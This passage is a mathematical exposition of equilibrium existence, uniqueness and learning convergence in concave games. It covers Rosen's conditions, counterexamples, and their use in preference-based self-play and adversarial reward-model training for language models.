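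$$\nabla_iu_i(x)\cdot(y_i-x_i)\le0,\qquad \nabla_iu_i(y)\cdot(x_i-y_i)\le0.$$

Multiplying both inequalities by $r_i$ and adding them up over all players gives

$$(x-y)\cdot\big(g(x,r)-g(y,r)\big)\ge0.$$

This contradicts diagonal strict concavity unless $x=y$.

The proof never uses compactness, so uniqueness also holds on unbounded strategy sets if an equilibrium exists, as Altman and colleagues point out. The proof does need separate strategy sets, because $y_i$ must be an allowed reply to $x_{-i}$. Under a shared constraint, diagonal strict concavity guarantees only that there is one normalised equilibrium for the weights $r$. The last section's game with payoffs $-(x-1)^2$ and $-(y-\tfrac12)^2$ is diagonally strictly concave but has a segment of equilibria.

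### The Jacobian test

Checking every pair of joint strategies is impractical, but Rosen also gave a test that uses derivatives. Let $G(x,r)$ be the Jacobian of the pseudogradient, the matrix of its partial derivatives in all the players' strategies. The game is diagonally strictly concave if $G+G^{T}$ is negative definite at every joint strategy, meaning that $d^{T}(G+G^{T})d<0$ for every non-zero vector $d$. To see why, let $d=x-y$ and follow the pseudogradient along the segment from $y$ to $x$:

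$$d\cdot\big(g(x,r)-g(y,r)\big)=\frac12\int_0^1 d^{T}\big(G+G^{T}\big)(y+td,\,r)\;d\ dt.$$

If the matrix is negative definite, the integral is negative.

The diagonal blocks of the matrix measure how each player's payoff curves in that player's own strategy. The off-diagonal blocks, or cross terms, measure how one player's strategy changes the slope of another player's payoff. Strong concavity in each player's own strategy bounds only the diagonal blocks.

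A small game shows why that is not enough. Two players choose $x$ and $y$ from $[-1,1]$, with payoffs

$$u_1=-\tfrac12x^2+a\,xy,\qquad u_2=-\tfrac12y^2+a\,xy.$$

Whatever $a$ is, each payoff has second derivative −1 in the player's own strategy, so each is strongly concave. With equal weights,

$$G+G^{T}=\begin{pmatrix}-2&2a\\2a&-2\end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are $-2+2a$ and $-2-2a$. Both are negative exactly when $a$ lies strictly between −1 and 1. Unequal weights only narrow this range.

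Player 1's best response is $ay$, cut off at −1 and 1, and player 2's is $ax$, cut off in the same way. This gives the following equilibria:

| $a$ | Largest eigenvalue | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | $(0,0)$ |
| 1 | 0 | every point with $x=y$ |
| 2 | 2 | $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ |
| −2 | 2 | $(0,0)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ |

At $a=2$, each player gets a payoff of 1.5 at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, but 0 at $(0,0)$. The curvature of a player's own payoff pulls its choice towards 0 with strength 1, while the other player's choice pushes it away from 0 with strength 2.

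Goodman (1980), in *A Note on Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points*, added a sufficient condition in a single page. Goodman's note also deals with the stability of the equilibrium when players adjust their strategies. Later authors usually cite it for a condition with three parts:

- each payoff is strictly concave in the player's own strategy,
- each payoff is convex in the other players' strategies,
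- the weighted total payoff $\sigma=\sum_i r_iu_i$ is concave in the joint strategy.

The condition works because the matrix in Rosen's test splits into three pieces:

$$G+G^{T}=\nabla^2\sigma+D-\sum_i r_iC_i.$$

Here $D$ contains the blocks $r_i\nabla_i^2u_i$ on its diagonal, and $C_i$ contains the second derivatives of $u_i$ in the other players' strategies. If each $\nabla_i^2u_i$ is negative definite, so is $D$, and the other two terms cannot make the sum positive. This condition is easier to check than the Jacobian test but covers fewer games. In the example above, the total payoff is concave only when $a$ is between −1/2 and 1/2, although the equilibrium is unique for every $a$ strictly between −1 and 1.

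### Unique equilibria that fail the test

A game can fail a uniqueness test and still have only one equilibrium. Altman and colleagues study players who bid for shares of a resource such as bandwidth. Player $i$ bids $b_i$, receives the share $b_i/\sum_jb_j$, and gets the payoff $U_i(\text{share})-b_i$. Earlier work had shown that this game has exactly one equilibrium when each $U_i$ is concave, smooth and increasing.

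With two players whose $U_i$ is the size of the share, the second derivative of player 1's payoff in its own bid is $-2b_2/(b_1+b_2)^3$. This is 0 when $b_2=0$, so no choice of weights makes the matrix negative definite there. Altman and colleagues could not settle whether diagonal strict concavity itself fails, but it does if bids may be 0. Between the bids $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$, only player 1's bid changes, and the slope of its payoff in that bid is −1 at both points because it already has the whole resource. The product in the definition is therefore 0, not negative. If all bids must be positive, the condition holds with equal weights, because the two shares always add up to 1 and so the cross terms cancel.

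For general $U_i$, Altman and colleagues replace the condition with a weaker one. Suppose that each player's strategy is a single non-negative number, and choose a function $T$ of the joint strategy that is positive at every equilibrium. The new condition is

$$\sum_i r_i\left(\frac{x_i}{T(x)}-\frac{y_i}{T(y)}\right)\left(T(x)\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_i}(x)-T(y)\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_i}(y)\right)<0$$

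whenever the rescaled strategies $x/T(x)$ and $y/T(y)$ differ. If $T$ is always 1, this is Rosen's condition. A proof like Rosen's shows that any two equilibria must agree after rescaling.

In the bidding game, $T$ is the sum of the bids, so the rescaled strategies are the players' shares $\beta_i$. The second bracket is the difference between two values of $U_i'(\beta_i)(1-\beta_i)-T$. The $T$ terms cancel in the sum because the shares always add up to 1. Since $U_i'(\beta_i)(1-\beta_i)$ falls as the share grows, the sum is negative whenever the two sets of shares differ. The equilibrium shares are therefore unique, and the first-order condition of any player who bids determines the total. In the two-player example, each player gets half the resource and bids 1/4.

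*Concave Pro-rata Games* (2023) reports another failure of Rosen's condition. In these games, players pay into a pool, which pays out a concave function of the total, split in proportion to their contributions. But the paper reverses Rosen's inequality for players who maximise their payoffs. In its smooth counterexample, the product is negative at the two points compared, as Rosen requires.

The conclusion is still right, as a pool with a cap shows. Let two players each pay in between 0 and 1, and let the pool pay out the total up to a limit of 1. Each player always gains by paying in more, so the only equilibrium is $(1,1)$. At the contributions $(0.95,0)$ the players' slopes are 1 and 1, and at $(0.8,0.25)$ they are about 0.23 and 0.73. With equal weights, the product in Rosen's condition is

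$$0.15\cdot0.77-0.25\cdot0.27\approx0.05,$$

which is positive. It is also positive whenever player 1's weight is the larger. If player 2's is larger, swapping the players' contributions gives a violation.

### Why zero-sum games are easier

In a two-player zero-sum game, the effect of player 2's strategy on player 1's slope is exactly the opposite of the effect of player 1's strategy on player 2's slope. With equal weights, the cross terms in $G+G^{T}$ therefore cancel, however large they are. The equilibrium is then unique as long as each payoff curves downwards in the player's own strategy. This still holds if each player also has a cost or penalty that depends only on their own strategy, because it adds nothing to the cross terms. For example, the payoffs $-\tfrac12x^2+2xy$ and $-\tfrac12y^2-2xy$ have the single equilibrium $(0,0)$, although the interaction is as strong as in the game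 with three equilibria.

If the interaction terms have opposite signs but different sizes, unequal weights can cancel them. For example, if player 1's payoff contains $2xy$ and player 2's contains $-6xy$, the cross terms cancel when player 1 has three times player 2's weight.

*Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) gives a uniqueness condition for two-player games that are equivalent to zero-sum games. It contrasts this condition with Rosen's, which it describes as restricting the cross derivatives. But when the players' weights are equal, the cross derivatives of these games cancel, so Rosen's test does not restrict them either.

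*Learning with minimal information in continuous games* (2018) uses Rosen's condition for a class that includes zero-sum games. It requires strict concavity for at least one player, but in general every player needs it. For example, if player 1 receives $-x^2$ and player 2 receives $x^2$, player 2's own strategy $y$ has no effect, so every point $(0,y)$ is an equilibrium.

The cancellation does not extend to three-player zero-sum games. The game with three equilibria becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who has only one strategy and whose payoff is the negative of the sum of the other players' payoffs.

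An ordinary matrix game never passes Rosen's test, because its payoffs are linear in each player's own policy. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, fails it despite having a unique equilibrium. A KL penalty or entropy bonus adds the missing curvature, and in a one-state zero-sum game any positive amount is enough. With several states, the added term must also outweigh any upward curvature in the payoffs. In the tied-policy game, the column player needs an entropy weight above 1/2, while any positive weight is enough for the row player.

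### The proof for language-model policies

Munos and colleagues use both of Rosen's theorems for their preference game between two language-model policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$. In this version, each player also pays a penalty for straying from a reference policy $\mu$:

$$R(\pi;\pi')=\mathcal P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tau\,KL_\rho(\pi,\mu),\qquad R(\pi';\pi)=\mathcal P(\pi'\succ\pi)-\tau\,KL_\rho(\pi',\mu).$$

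The subscript $\rho$ means the penalty is an average over prompts, weighted by how often each occurs. The preference model is antisymmetric, so $\mathcal P(\pi\succ\pi')$ and $\mathcal P(\pi'\succ\pi)$ add up to 1.

The payoffs are concave in each player's own response distribution, so existence follows from Theorem 1. For uniqueness, Munos and colleagues check Theorem 2 with equal weights. Player 1's slope in the probability of response $y$ to a prompt is, up to the frequency of the prompt and a constant that later cancels,

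$$\mathcal P(y\succ\pi')-\tau\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

Take two joint policies, $(\pi_1,\pi_1')$ and $(\pi_2,\pi_2')$, and multiply the difference between their pseudogradients by the difference between the policies. The result contains eight preference scores. Four come from the two pairs that play each other within the same joint policy, and these enter with a plus sign. Each pair's two scores add up to 1, so the four add up to 2. The other four match a policy from one joint policy against an opponent from the other. They also add up to 2, but enter with a minus sign, so all the preference terms cancel. Let $J(p,q)=KL_\rho(p,q)+KL_\rho(q,p)$ be the sum of the divergences between two policies in both directions. The logarithms then leave

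$$-\tau\,\big[J(\pi_1,\pi_2)+J(\pi_1',\pi_2')\big].$$

This is negative unless the two joint policies are the same, so the equilibrium is unique for every $\tau>0$.

The proof does not discuss the edge of the simplex, where some response has probability 0 and the slope of the penalty is infinite. This gap is easy to close if the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. A player's best response to $\pi'$ is then proportional to $\mu(y)\exp(\mathcal P(y\succ\pi')/\tau)$, which is positive for every $y$, so all equilibria lie inside the simplex, where the gradients are finite. The same argument covers players who must choose from a compact convex set of response distributions, if the set contains a policy that gives every response a positive probability. Every prompt must also have a positive probability, as Munos and colleagues assume, because nothing constrains a policy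 on prompts that never occur.

Uniqueness also implies that both players use the same policy in equilibrium. Because the game is symmetric, swapping the players' policies in an equilibrium also gives an equilibrium. If there is only one equilibrium, the swap must leave it unchanged, so the two policies are equal. A designer can therefore look for one policy instead of a pair.

Without the penalty, there may be many equilibria. If people like all responses equally, every policy scores 1/2 against every other, so every pair of policies is an equilibrium. Adding the penalty leaves only one equilibrium in this example, in which both players use the reference policy.

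### Other penalties

*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two-player preference game but replaces the KL penalty with a general convex function $R(\pi,\mu)$. Its proof cites Sion's minimax theorem instead of Rosen's theorems. Sion's theorem shows that an equilibrium exists when one player's payoff is concave in its own policy and convex in the opponent's, but not that it is unique. For example, $R = 0$ is convex, but the game with equally liked responses then has many equilibria.

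Uniqueness follows from their further assumption that $R$ is at least as strongly convex as the negative entropy. Putting $R$ into the proof by Munos and colleagues leaves a remainder at least as negative as the KL terms above.

Of the penalties that Tang and colleagues test, only the forward KL divergence, $KL(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$, violates this assumption. The equilibrium is still unique with this penalty. Their own calculation shows that, for two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the penalty contributes

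$$-\tau\sum_y\frac{\mu(y)\,\big(\pi_1(y)-\pi_2(y)\big)^2}{\pi_1(y)\,\pi_2(y)}$$

to the sum in Rosen's condition. This is negative for any two different policies if the reference gives every response a positive probability. The assumption is therefore stronger than uniqueness requires, although their convergence proof uses it.

### A game that is not zero-sum

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, apply similar reasoning to a different kind of game. A process reward model judges whether each step of a solution is correct. In their method, a generator rewrites correct steps to introduce errors, and the reward model tries to detect them. The rewards are as follows:

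| Generator's step | Verdict | Generator | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Accepted | 1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | Rejected | 0 | 1 |
| Correct | Accepted | −1 | 1 |
| Correct | Rejected | −1 | −1 |

The rewards do not add up to a constant, so the game is not zero-sum. Each player also pays a KL penalty with weight $\tau$ and receives an entropy bonus with weight $c_H$. Juneja and colleagues argue that these terms make each payoff strongly concave in the player's own policy, that the game is therefore strongly monotone, and that certain gradient methods converge to its unique equilibrium at a linear rate. Strong monotonicity is a stronger form of diagonal strict concavity with equal weights. The convergence proof in their appendix assumes strong monotonicity.

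The step from strong concavity to strong monotonicity is invalid in general, as the game with three equilibria shows. Adding entropy or KL terms does not make it valid. Suppose two players each choose one of two actions, and each receives 1 if the actions match, plus an entropy bonus with weight $\tau$. Their payoffs are strongly concave for every $\tau>0$, but the game has three equilibria whenever $\tau<\tfrac12$. Juneja and colleagues set both $\tau$ and $c_H$ to 0.01. Their argument cites Munos and colleagues, whose proof also relies on the preference terms cancelling.

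The reward table shows whether the cross terms cancel here too. Let $p$ be the probability that the generator produces a particular incorrect step, and $q$ the probability that the reward model accepts it. This step contributes $pq$ to the generator's payoff and $p(1-2q)$ to the reward model's. With equal weights, the cross terms are $1-2=-1$. Suppose that the generator's only alternative is a correct step, and that the penalty applies in full to each verdict. At $p=q=\tfrac12$ with the published coefficients, the part of $G+G^{T}$ that belongs to $p$ and $q$ is

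$$\begin{pmatrix}-0.16&-1\\-1&-0.16\end{pmatrix}.$$

One of its eigenvalues is 0.84, so the game is not monotone, let alone strongly monotone.

The equilibrium policies are nevertheless unique if each player can use any policy and the pretrained models give every action a positive probability. Weighting the generator twice as heavily as the reward model cancels the cross terms for incorrect steps. The cross terms for correct steps remain, but the generator gets −1 on those steps whatever the verdict. Rosen's theorem therefore implies that the generator's policy and the verdicts on incorrect steps are unique. The verdicts on correct steps are also unique, because the reward model has a single best response to the generator's policy.

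The argument is simpler if the reward model's penalty is an average over the steps it evaluates, as it is in training. The generator then affects only how often each step occurs, so the best verdict on a step does not depend on the generator's policy. The generator has a single best response to these verdicts.

This restores uniqueness but not the convergence theorem, which still needs strong monotonicity. The theorem also treats the networks' weights as the strategies. A strongly monotone game has at most one equilibrium, but reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights without changing its policy. Any equilibrium in weights therefore has others with the same policies, so the game cannot be strongly monotone in the weights. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in a footnote, where they write that an equilibrium in policies need not correspond to any single setting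 of the weights, and that they do not claim to find one.

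## Whether learning reaches the equilibrium

A game can have an equilibrium that its learners never reach, because their strategies may keep circling it. Whether the strategies converge depends on the game and on the learners' update rule.

### Rosen's gradient dynamics

Rosen described players who are not yet in equilibrium by a system of differential equations. Each player changes its strategy in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest, at a speed proportional to its weight $r_i$:

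$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=r_i\,\nabla_iu_i(x).$$

At the edge of the allowed set, the players drop the part of their movement that would take them outside it. Rosen proved that the joint strategy converges to the unique equilibrium from every starting point if $G+G^T$, the matrix in the test for diagonal strict concavity, is negative definite everywhere.

With separate strategy sets, a short argument shows why, and also shows that the speeds don't have to match the weights. Suppose that the game is diagonally strictly concave for the weights $r$, and let each player move at any constant speed $d_i>0$ instead of $r_i$. Measure the distance to the equilibrium $x^*$ by

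$$D=\sum_i\frac{r_i}{d_i}\,\|x_i-x_i^*\|^2.$$

The speeds cancel when we differentiate $D$, and stopping at an edge can only make $D$ fall faster. At $x^*$ no player gains by moving towards $x_i$, so $(x-x^*)\cdot g(x^*,r)\le0$. Therefore

$$\frac{dD}{dt}\le 2(x-x^*)\cdot g(x,r)\le 2(x-x^*)\cdot\big(g(x,r)-g(x^*,r)\big)<0$$

whenever $x\neq x^*$. The designer needs to know that suitable weights exist, but not what they are.

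Under a shared constraint, the players' speeds do affect which equilibrium they reach. In Rosen's dynamics, the two players with payoffs $-(x-1)^2$ and $-(y-\tfrac12)^2$ and the limit $x+y\le1$ settle at $(3/4,1/4)$ if they move equally fast, but at $(2/3,1/3)$ if player 2 moves twice as fast as player 1. A difference in learning rates can therefore change how players divide a shared resource.

Computers take discrete steps instead of moving continuously. *Structural Solutions For Additively Coupled Sum Constrained Games* (2010) calls the stepwise version gradient play and warns that it needs small steps, which usually slow it down. For example, suppose the payoffs are $-\tfrac12x^2+2xy$ and $-\tfrac12y^2-2xy$. A step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the equilibrium at $(0,0)$ by $\sqrt{1-2\eta+5\eta^2}$, which is below 1 only if $\eta<0.4$. The best step size, 0.2, shortens the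 distance by about 11% per round. Without the interaction terms, a single step of size 1 would reach the equilibrium.

*Small-Gain Nash* (2025) replaces Rosen's condition with a coarser one, based on bounds on the curvature of each player's payoff and on how strongly the players affect one another's slopes. If two players' payoffs have curvature of at least $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ in their own strategies, and their effects on each other's slopes are at most $L_{12}$ and $L_{21}$, then $\mu_1\mu_2>L_{12}L_{21}$ guarantees convergence. This condition ignores the signs of the interactions, so it cannot show convergence in the game above, where the curvatures are 1 and the effects are 2. Gradient play still converges there because the interactions cancel.

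Learners often don't know their gradients either. *Learning with minimal information in continuous games* studies players who each observe only their own payoff. Each player raises or lowers its strategy by a small random amount, then moves in the direction that increased its payoff, by an amount proportional to the change in payoff. All players experiment at once, so the others cause part of each change, but their experiments are random and these effects cancel on average. The paper proves that in games of the kind Rosen studied, if there is only one equilibrium, this process reaches it with probability 1.

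### Circling and drifting

Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty*, consider a zero-sum game in which the players choose any real numbers $x$ and $y$, and player 1 receives $-xy$ while player 2 receives $xy$. The only equilibrium is $(0,0)$. If both players follow their gradients, $x$ changes at rate $-y$ and $y$ at rate $x$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}(x^2+y^2)=-2xy+2xy=0.$$

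The players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. The payoffs have no curvature, so the product in Rosen's condition is 0, but the condition requires it to be negative.

Discrete steps are worse, because each one multiplies the players' distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance after 100 rounds is about 1.64 times what it was at the start.

Players can avoid this by changing the learning rule. In the extragradient method, which *Small-Gain Nash* mentions as an improvement for such games, each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the trial point, and then uses that gradient to step from its original position. In this game, each round multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1-\eta^2+\eta^4}$, a reduction of about 0.5% when $\eta=0.1$. A designer can also change the payoffs. Subtracting $\tfrac{\tau}{2}x^2$ from player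 1's payoff and $\tfrac{\tau}{2}y^2$ from player 2's makes the players spiral inward instead of circling. Here the equilibrium stays at $(0,0)$, but in general a penalty moves it.

Learners usually estimate their gradients from samples, so every step is noisy. Lotidis and colleagues add random shocks of constant size $\sigma$ to the continuous dynamics. In the circling game, the expected squared distance from the equilibrium then grows by $2\sigma^2$ per unit of time, and the average time the players take to get closer to the equilibrium than they started is infinite. In their comparison game, where each player loses half the square of its own number and gains half the square of the other's, the expected squared distance settles at $\sigma^2$.

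Their general results follow the same division. In strongly monotone games, play may leave the neighbourhood of the equilibrium infinitely often, but it returns in finite time on average and spends most of its time nearby. The neighbourhood grows with the noise. Similar results hold for learners that take steps with a constant learning rate, so even in the most favourable games, a learner's last policy is a random point, usually near the equilibrium. A learning rate that shrinks to 0 gives convergence in strongly monotone games, but learning becomes very slow.

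Gradient learners can also settle in a game that has no equilibrium. In the tied-policy game from the section on concavity, the row player's slope is $2q-1$ and the column player's is $2(q-p)$. If they start at $p=0.5$ and $q=0.6$, they spiral outwards until $q$ reaches 0, and then $p$ falls to 0 as well. At $p=q=0$ the column player's slope is 0, so both stop. The column player earns 0 there and could earn 1 by always playing L, but its slope doesn't reflect this because small changes in $q$ hardly alter its payoff. A little exploration would push the players away from this point, and they would keep moving. Stable training curves are therefore weak evidence that learners have reached an equilibrium.

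### Restricted learners in self-play

Bowling and Veloso ran an early test of whether learners with restricted policies find their equilibrium. They used WoLF-PHC (WoLF stands for "Win or Learn Fast"), a method they had published in 2002. The learner estimates the value of each action and gradually shifts its policy towards the best one. It shifts slowly while it is doing better than its average past policy would, and quickly while it is doing worse. This change of speed can make policies that would otherwise circle the equilibrium spiral in towards it.

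Bowling and Veloso had two copies of the learner play each other in rock-paper-scissors and Colonel Blotto, with and without a restriction on one copy. They changed the restricted copy so that it learned the values of the corner strategies of its policy set, instead of the values of single actions, and adjusted the weights with which it mixed those strategies. They did not change the other copy or tell it about its opponent's restriction. They used very small learning rates and long runs to make the path of play visible.

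Play converged to the equilibrium in all four cases. Without restrictions, the rock-paper-scissors players each ended up choosing every action a third of the time. When one of them had to play paper exactly half the time, play converged to the restricted equilibrium worked out earlier, where the unrestricted player earns 1/6 per round instead of 0. In the restricted version of Colonel Blotto, the unrestricted player's expected reward rose from −14/9 to 0. The unrestricted learner therefore exploited its opponent's restriction without any information about it.

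Learning also converged faster in the restricted games. The restricted player had one number to learn instead of two in rock-paper-scissors, and two instead of four in Colonel Blotto. The difference in speed was largest in Blotto, where Bowling and Veloso plotted the two runs on time scales that differ by a factor of four. They expected a greater benefit in games with many states but tested only games with one state, where convex policy sets guarantee an equilibrium. The experiments therefore do not show what learners do without that guarantee. WoLF-PHC had converged in self-play in experiments, but there was no general proof that it must.

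### Rates for potential games

For potential games there are now bounds on how long learning takes. Barakat and colleagues let every player follow its own gradient at the same time, with payoffs that may be nonlinear in the occupancy measures. They measure progress by the Nash gap, which is the most that any player could gain by changing only its own policy. With exact gradients and a step size of at most $1/\beta$, the average gap over $T$ rounds is at most $\varepsilon$ if

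$$T\ \ge\ \frac{32\,C^2\beta\,(\Phi_{\max}-\Phi_{\min})}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\beta$ limits how fast the gradients can change, $\Phi_{\max}-\Phi_{\min}$ is the range of the potential function, and $C$ is the constant from gradient domination. The proof works because every step raises the potential unless the players are near a stationary point, and gradient domination makes each near-stationary point an approximate equilibrium.

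The cost rises when the players must estimate their gradients from play:

| What the players can use | Cost of an average gap of $\varepsilon$ | Effect of halving $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds | 4 times as many rounds |
| A simulator that can start from any state and action | about $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples | 16 times as many samples |
| Only games played with their current policies | about $1/\varepsilon^5$ samples | 32 times as many samples |

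The number of players has little effect on the number of rounds, because the rounds depend on the sum of the players' action counts and not on the number of joint actions. Ten players with five actions each have 50 actions in total, but almost ten million joint actions.

With $C=100$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the worst-case bound on the number of rounds needed for an average gap of 0.1 is 3.2 billion times $\beta$ times the range of the potential. Actual learners may be much faster. A bound on the average gap guarantees an approximate equilibrium in some round, but not necessarily in the last one. With exact gradients, the gap does go to 0 in the limit. The results assume that each player can use all of its policies, so they do not cover tied policies or networks of a fixed size.

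A potential game may have several equilibria, and learners may reach a poor one. Suppose two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Hare always earns 3, while stag earns 4 if both choose it and 0 otherwise. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. A hunter gains by moving towards stag only if the other chooses it more than three quarters of the time, so two gradient learners that start with even odds end up hunting hare. They earn 3 each, with a Nash gap of 0. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists this as a general difficulty, because noisy independent learning tends to select the equilibrium that is safer against an uncertain partner over the one that has the higher payoff.

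### What self-play reaches on average

Outside potential games and games that meet Rosen's condition, play is usually not guaranteed to settle at an equilibrium. But many learning rules still guarantee no regret, which means that in the long run the learner's average payoff is at least what it would have earned by playing the best single strategy in every round. In a concave game, gradient steps that shrink at a suitable rate have this property whatever the other players do.

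If all players have no regret, their joint play over time approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution $\sigma$ over joint strategies such that

$$E_{x\sim\sigma}\big[u_i(x)\big]\ \ge\ E_{x\sim\sigma}\big[u_i(x_i',x_{-i})\big]\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every strategy } x_i'.$$

If the joint strategy is drawn from $\sigma$, no player $i$ can gain by deciding before the draw to play $x_i'$ whatever the result. When $\sigma$ gives equal weight to the joint strategy of each round, the inequality is exactly the condition that player $i$ has no regret.

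A coarse correlated equilibrium can be far from a Nash equilibrium. In the six-step rock-paper-scissors cycle from the first section, each player earns 0 on average and uses every action equally often, so any fixed action would also have earned 0. The six rounds together therefore form a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though in every round one of the players could have gained by switching actions.

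A correlated equilibrium meets a stricter condition, that no player can gain by changing its strategy even after learning which strategy the draw has given it. The cycle does not meet this condition. When the row player plays rock, its opponent plays paper half the time and scissors half the time, so the row player would do better with scissors. Garrido-Merchán points out that people often say no-regret self-play reaches correlated equilibria, when it reaches only coarse ones.

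In games that meet Rosen's condition, the Nash equilibrium $x^*$ is also the only correlated equilibrium, because under any other distribution some player could gain by moving a little from its drawn strategy towards $x_i^*$. But these games can have other coarse correlated equilibria. For example, the game with payoffs $-\tfrac12x^2+0.6xy$ and $-\tfrac12y^2+0.6xy$ on $[-1,1]$ has a unique Nash equilibrium at $(0,0)$. If a fair coin chooses between $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, both players earn 0.1, while any fixed strategy earns at most 0 against an opponent whose average strategy is 0. Gradient play converges to $(0,0)$ in this game, but the absence of regret alone is not enough to prove it.

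When both players have no regret in a two-player zero-sum game with concave payoffs, the average of each player's strategies approaches an equilibrium. In the circling game, for instance, the players' average position is the equilibrium $(0,0)$. To use this average, a designer must average the action probabilities or draw one of the past policies at random.

Most independent learners are uncoupled, meaning that a player's updates don't depend on the other players' payoffs. Garrido-Merchán discusses theorems that rule out convergence to a Nash equilibrium in general for such learners. The theorems leave some room for rules based on random search. According to *Learning with minimal information in continuous games*, players who learn by trial and error in finite games can be close to an equilibrium for a large fraction of the time, though they don't stay there.

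### KL-regularised self-play in language models

Like the circling game, the preference game between two language-model policies lacks curvature without a penalty. Tang and colleagues tested whether adding one improves training.

In each iteration of their method, the current policy $\pi_t$ answers a set of prompts, and a preference model estimates how often people would prefer each response $y$ to the policy's other responses. The next policy minimises

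$$E_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\eta\left(\mathcal P(y\succ\pi_t)-\tfrac12\right)\right]^2+\lambda\,R(\pi,\mu).$$

The first term makes a response more likely if it beats the current policy more than half the time, and less likely if it usually loses. The second term penalises distance from the reference policy $\mu$. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives SPPO, an existing method that served as the baseline. Tang and colleagues compared the two methods on AlpacaEval 2, where another language model judges a model's responses against a fixed opponent's. The benchmark applies a correction to remove the advantage of long answers.

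| Base model | Win rate without the penalty | Win rate with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 35.4% |
| LLaMA-8B | 38.77% | 43.66% |
| Gemma-2B | 50.54% | 51.83% |

Raising the weight on the $KL(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$ penalty made responses shorter, while the $KL(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$ penalty raised the win rate before the correction for length. Combining the two worked best for Mistral.

The gains are evidence that the penalty helps, but not that it helps by bringing play closer to an equilibrium. Tang and colleagues tuned the penalty and give another reason it should work. Their preference model has only 0.4 billion parameters and may be unreliable on responses unlike those of the reference policy, so staying close to the reference protects against the model's errors. A win rate against a fixed opponent also doesn't measure the Nash gap. Measuring that gap would require training a new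 policy to beat the final one.

Their convergence theorem applies to the last policy rather than an average of policies, and it requires a sufficiently convex penalty and a step size $\eta$ no larger than the penalty's weight in the game. It treats the probabilities of whole responses as the strategy and assumes that each update reaches its exact minimum. The experiments instead trained neural networks on samples. The comparison with other iterative methods for Mistral used the third iteration, which is early given that the theorem describes the limit.

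### How hard it is to compute an equilibrium

Some concave games are probably too hard for any method to solve quickly. In *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points* (2022), Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis proved that computing an approximate equilibrium of a concave game is PPAD-complete.

PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, by an argument about networks of arrows. Each node in such a network has at most one arrow coming in and one going out, and a short program computes the neighbours of any node. Given a node with an arrow going out but none coming in, the task is to find another node with exactly one arrow. One must exist, because the network is finite and the path from the given node never revisits a node, so it has to end. But the network may have $2^{100}$ nodes, and following the path could take almost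 as many steps. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if every other problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently. No known algorithm solves PPAD-complete problems in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of the input size.

Finding an equilibrium of a finite game was already known to be PPAD-complete, and finite games are concave games, so finding an equilibrium of a concave game is PPAD-hard. Kapron and Samieefar explain that the difficult part is showing that the problem belongs to PPAD when the strategy sets are general convex sets. They give an alternative proof that uses variational inequalities, the type of condition that defines a first-order stationary point.

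The 2022 paper also shows that the problem stays PPAD-hard even when every payoff is a strongly concave polynomial of constant degree and each strategy is a list of numbers that can vary independently within fixed intervals. These games meet all of Rosen's conditions for existence, and each player's best response is unique and easy to compute. The difficulty comes from how the players' choices affect one another.

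In a strongly monotone game, by contrast, gradient play with a suitable step size shortens the distance to the equilibrium by a fixed factor every round. The number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the required accuracy and with the square of the ratio between the maximum rate at which the players' gradients change and the strength of the monotonicity. Unless every problem in PPAD is easy, the hard games must therefore either not be strongly monotone or have an extremely large ratio.

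The theorem also limits learning. If some efficient learning rule quickly reached an approximate equilibrium in every concave game, one could solve any PPAD problem efficiently by simulating the learners. But the theorem applies to a family of games and does not show that any particular game is hard. One can solve rock-paper-scissors by hand, with or without the restriction, and linear programming finds the equilibria of very large two-player zero-sum matrix games. For a particular learning problem, it helps to know whether the game is zero-sum, has a potential function or meets Rosen's condition for uniqueness.

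Even in a hard game, it is often easy to check whether a given joint strategy is an equilibrium. One maximises each player's payoff in turn with the other players' strategies fixed, which in a concave game is an ordinary concave maximisation. For neural-network policies, one can train a new policy for one player against the fixed opponents. If it earns more than that player's current policy, the joint policy is not an equilibrium, and the difference is a lower bound on the Nash gap. If it doesn't, training may have failed to find a better policy that exists.
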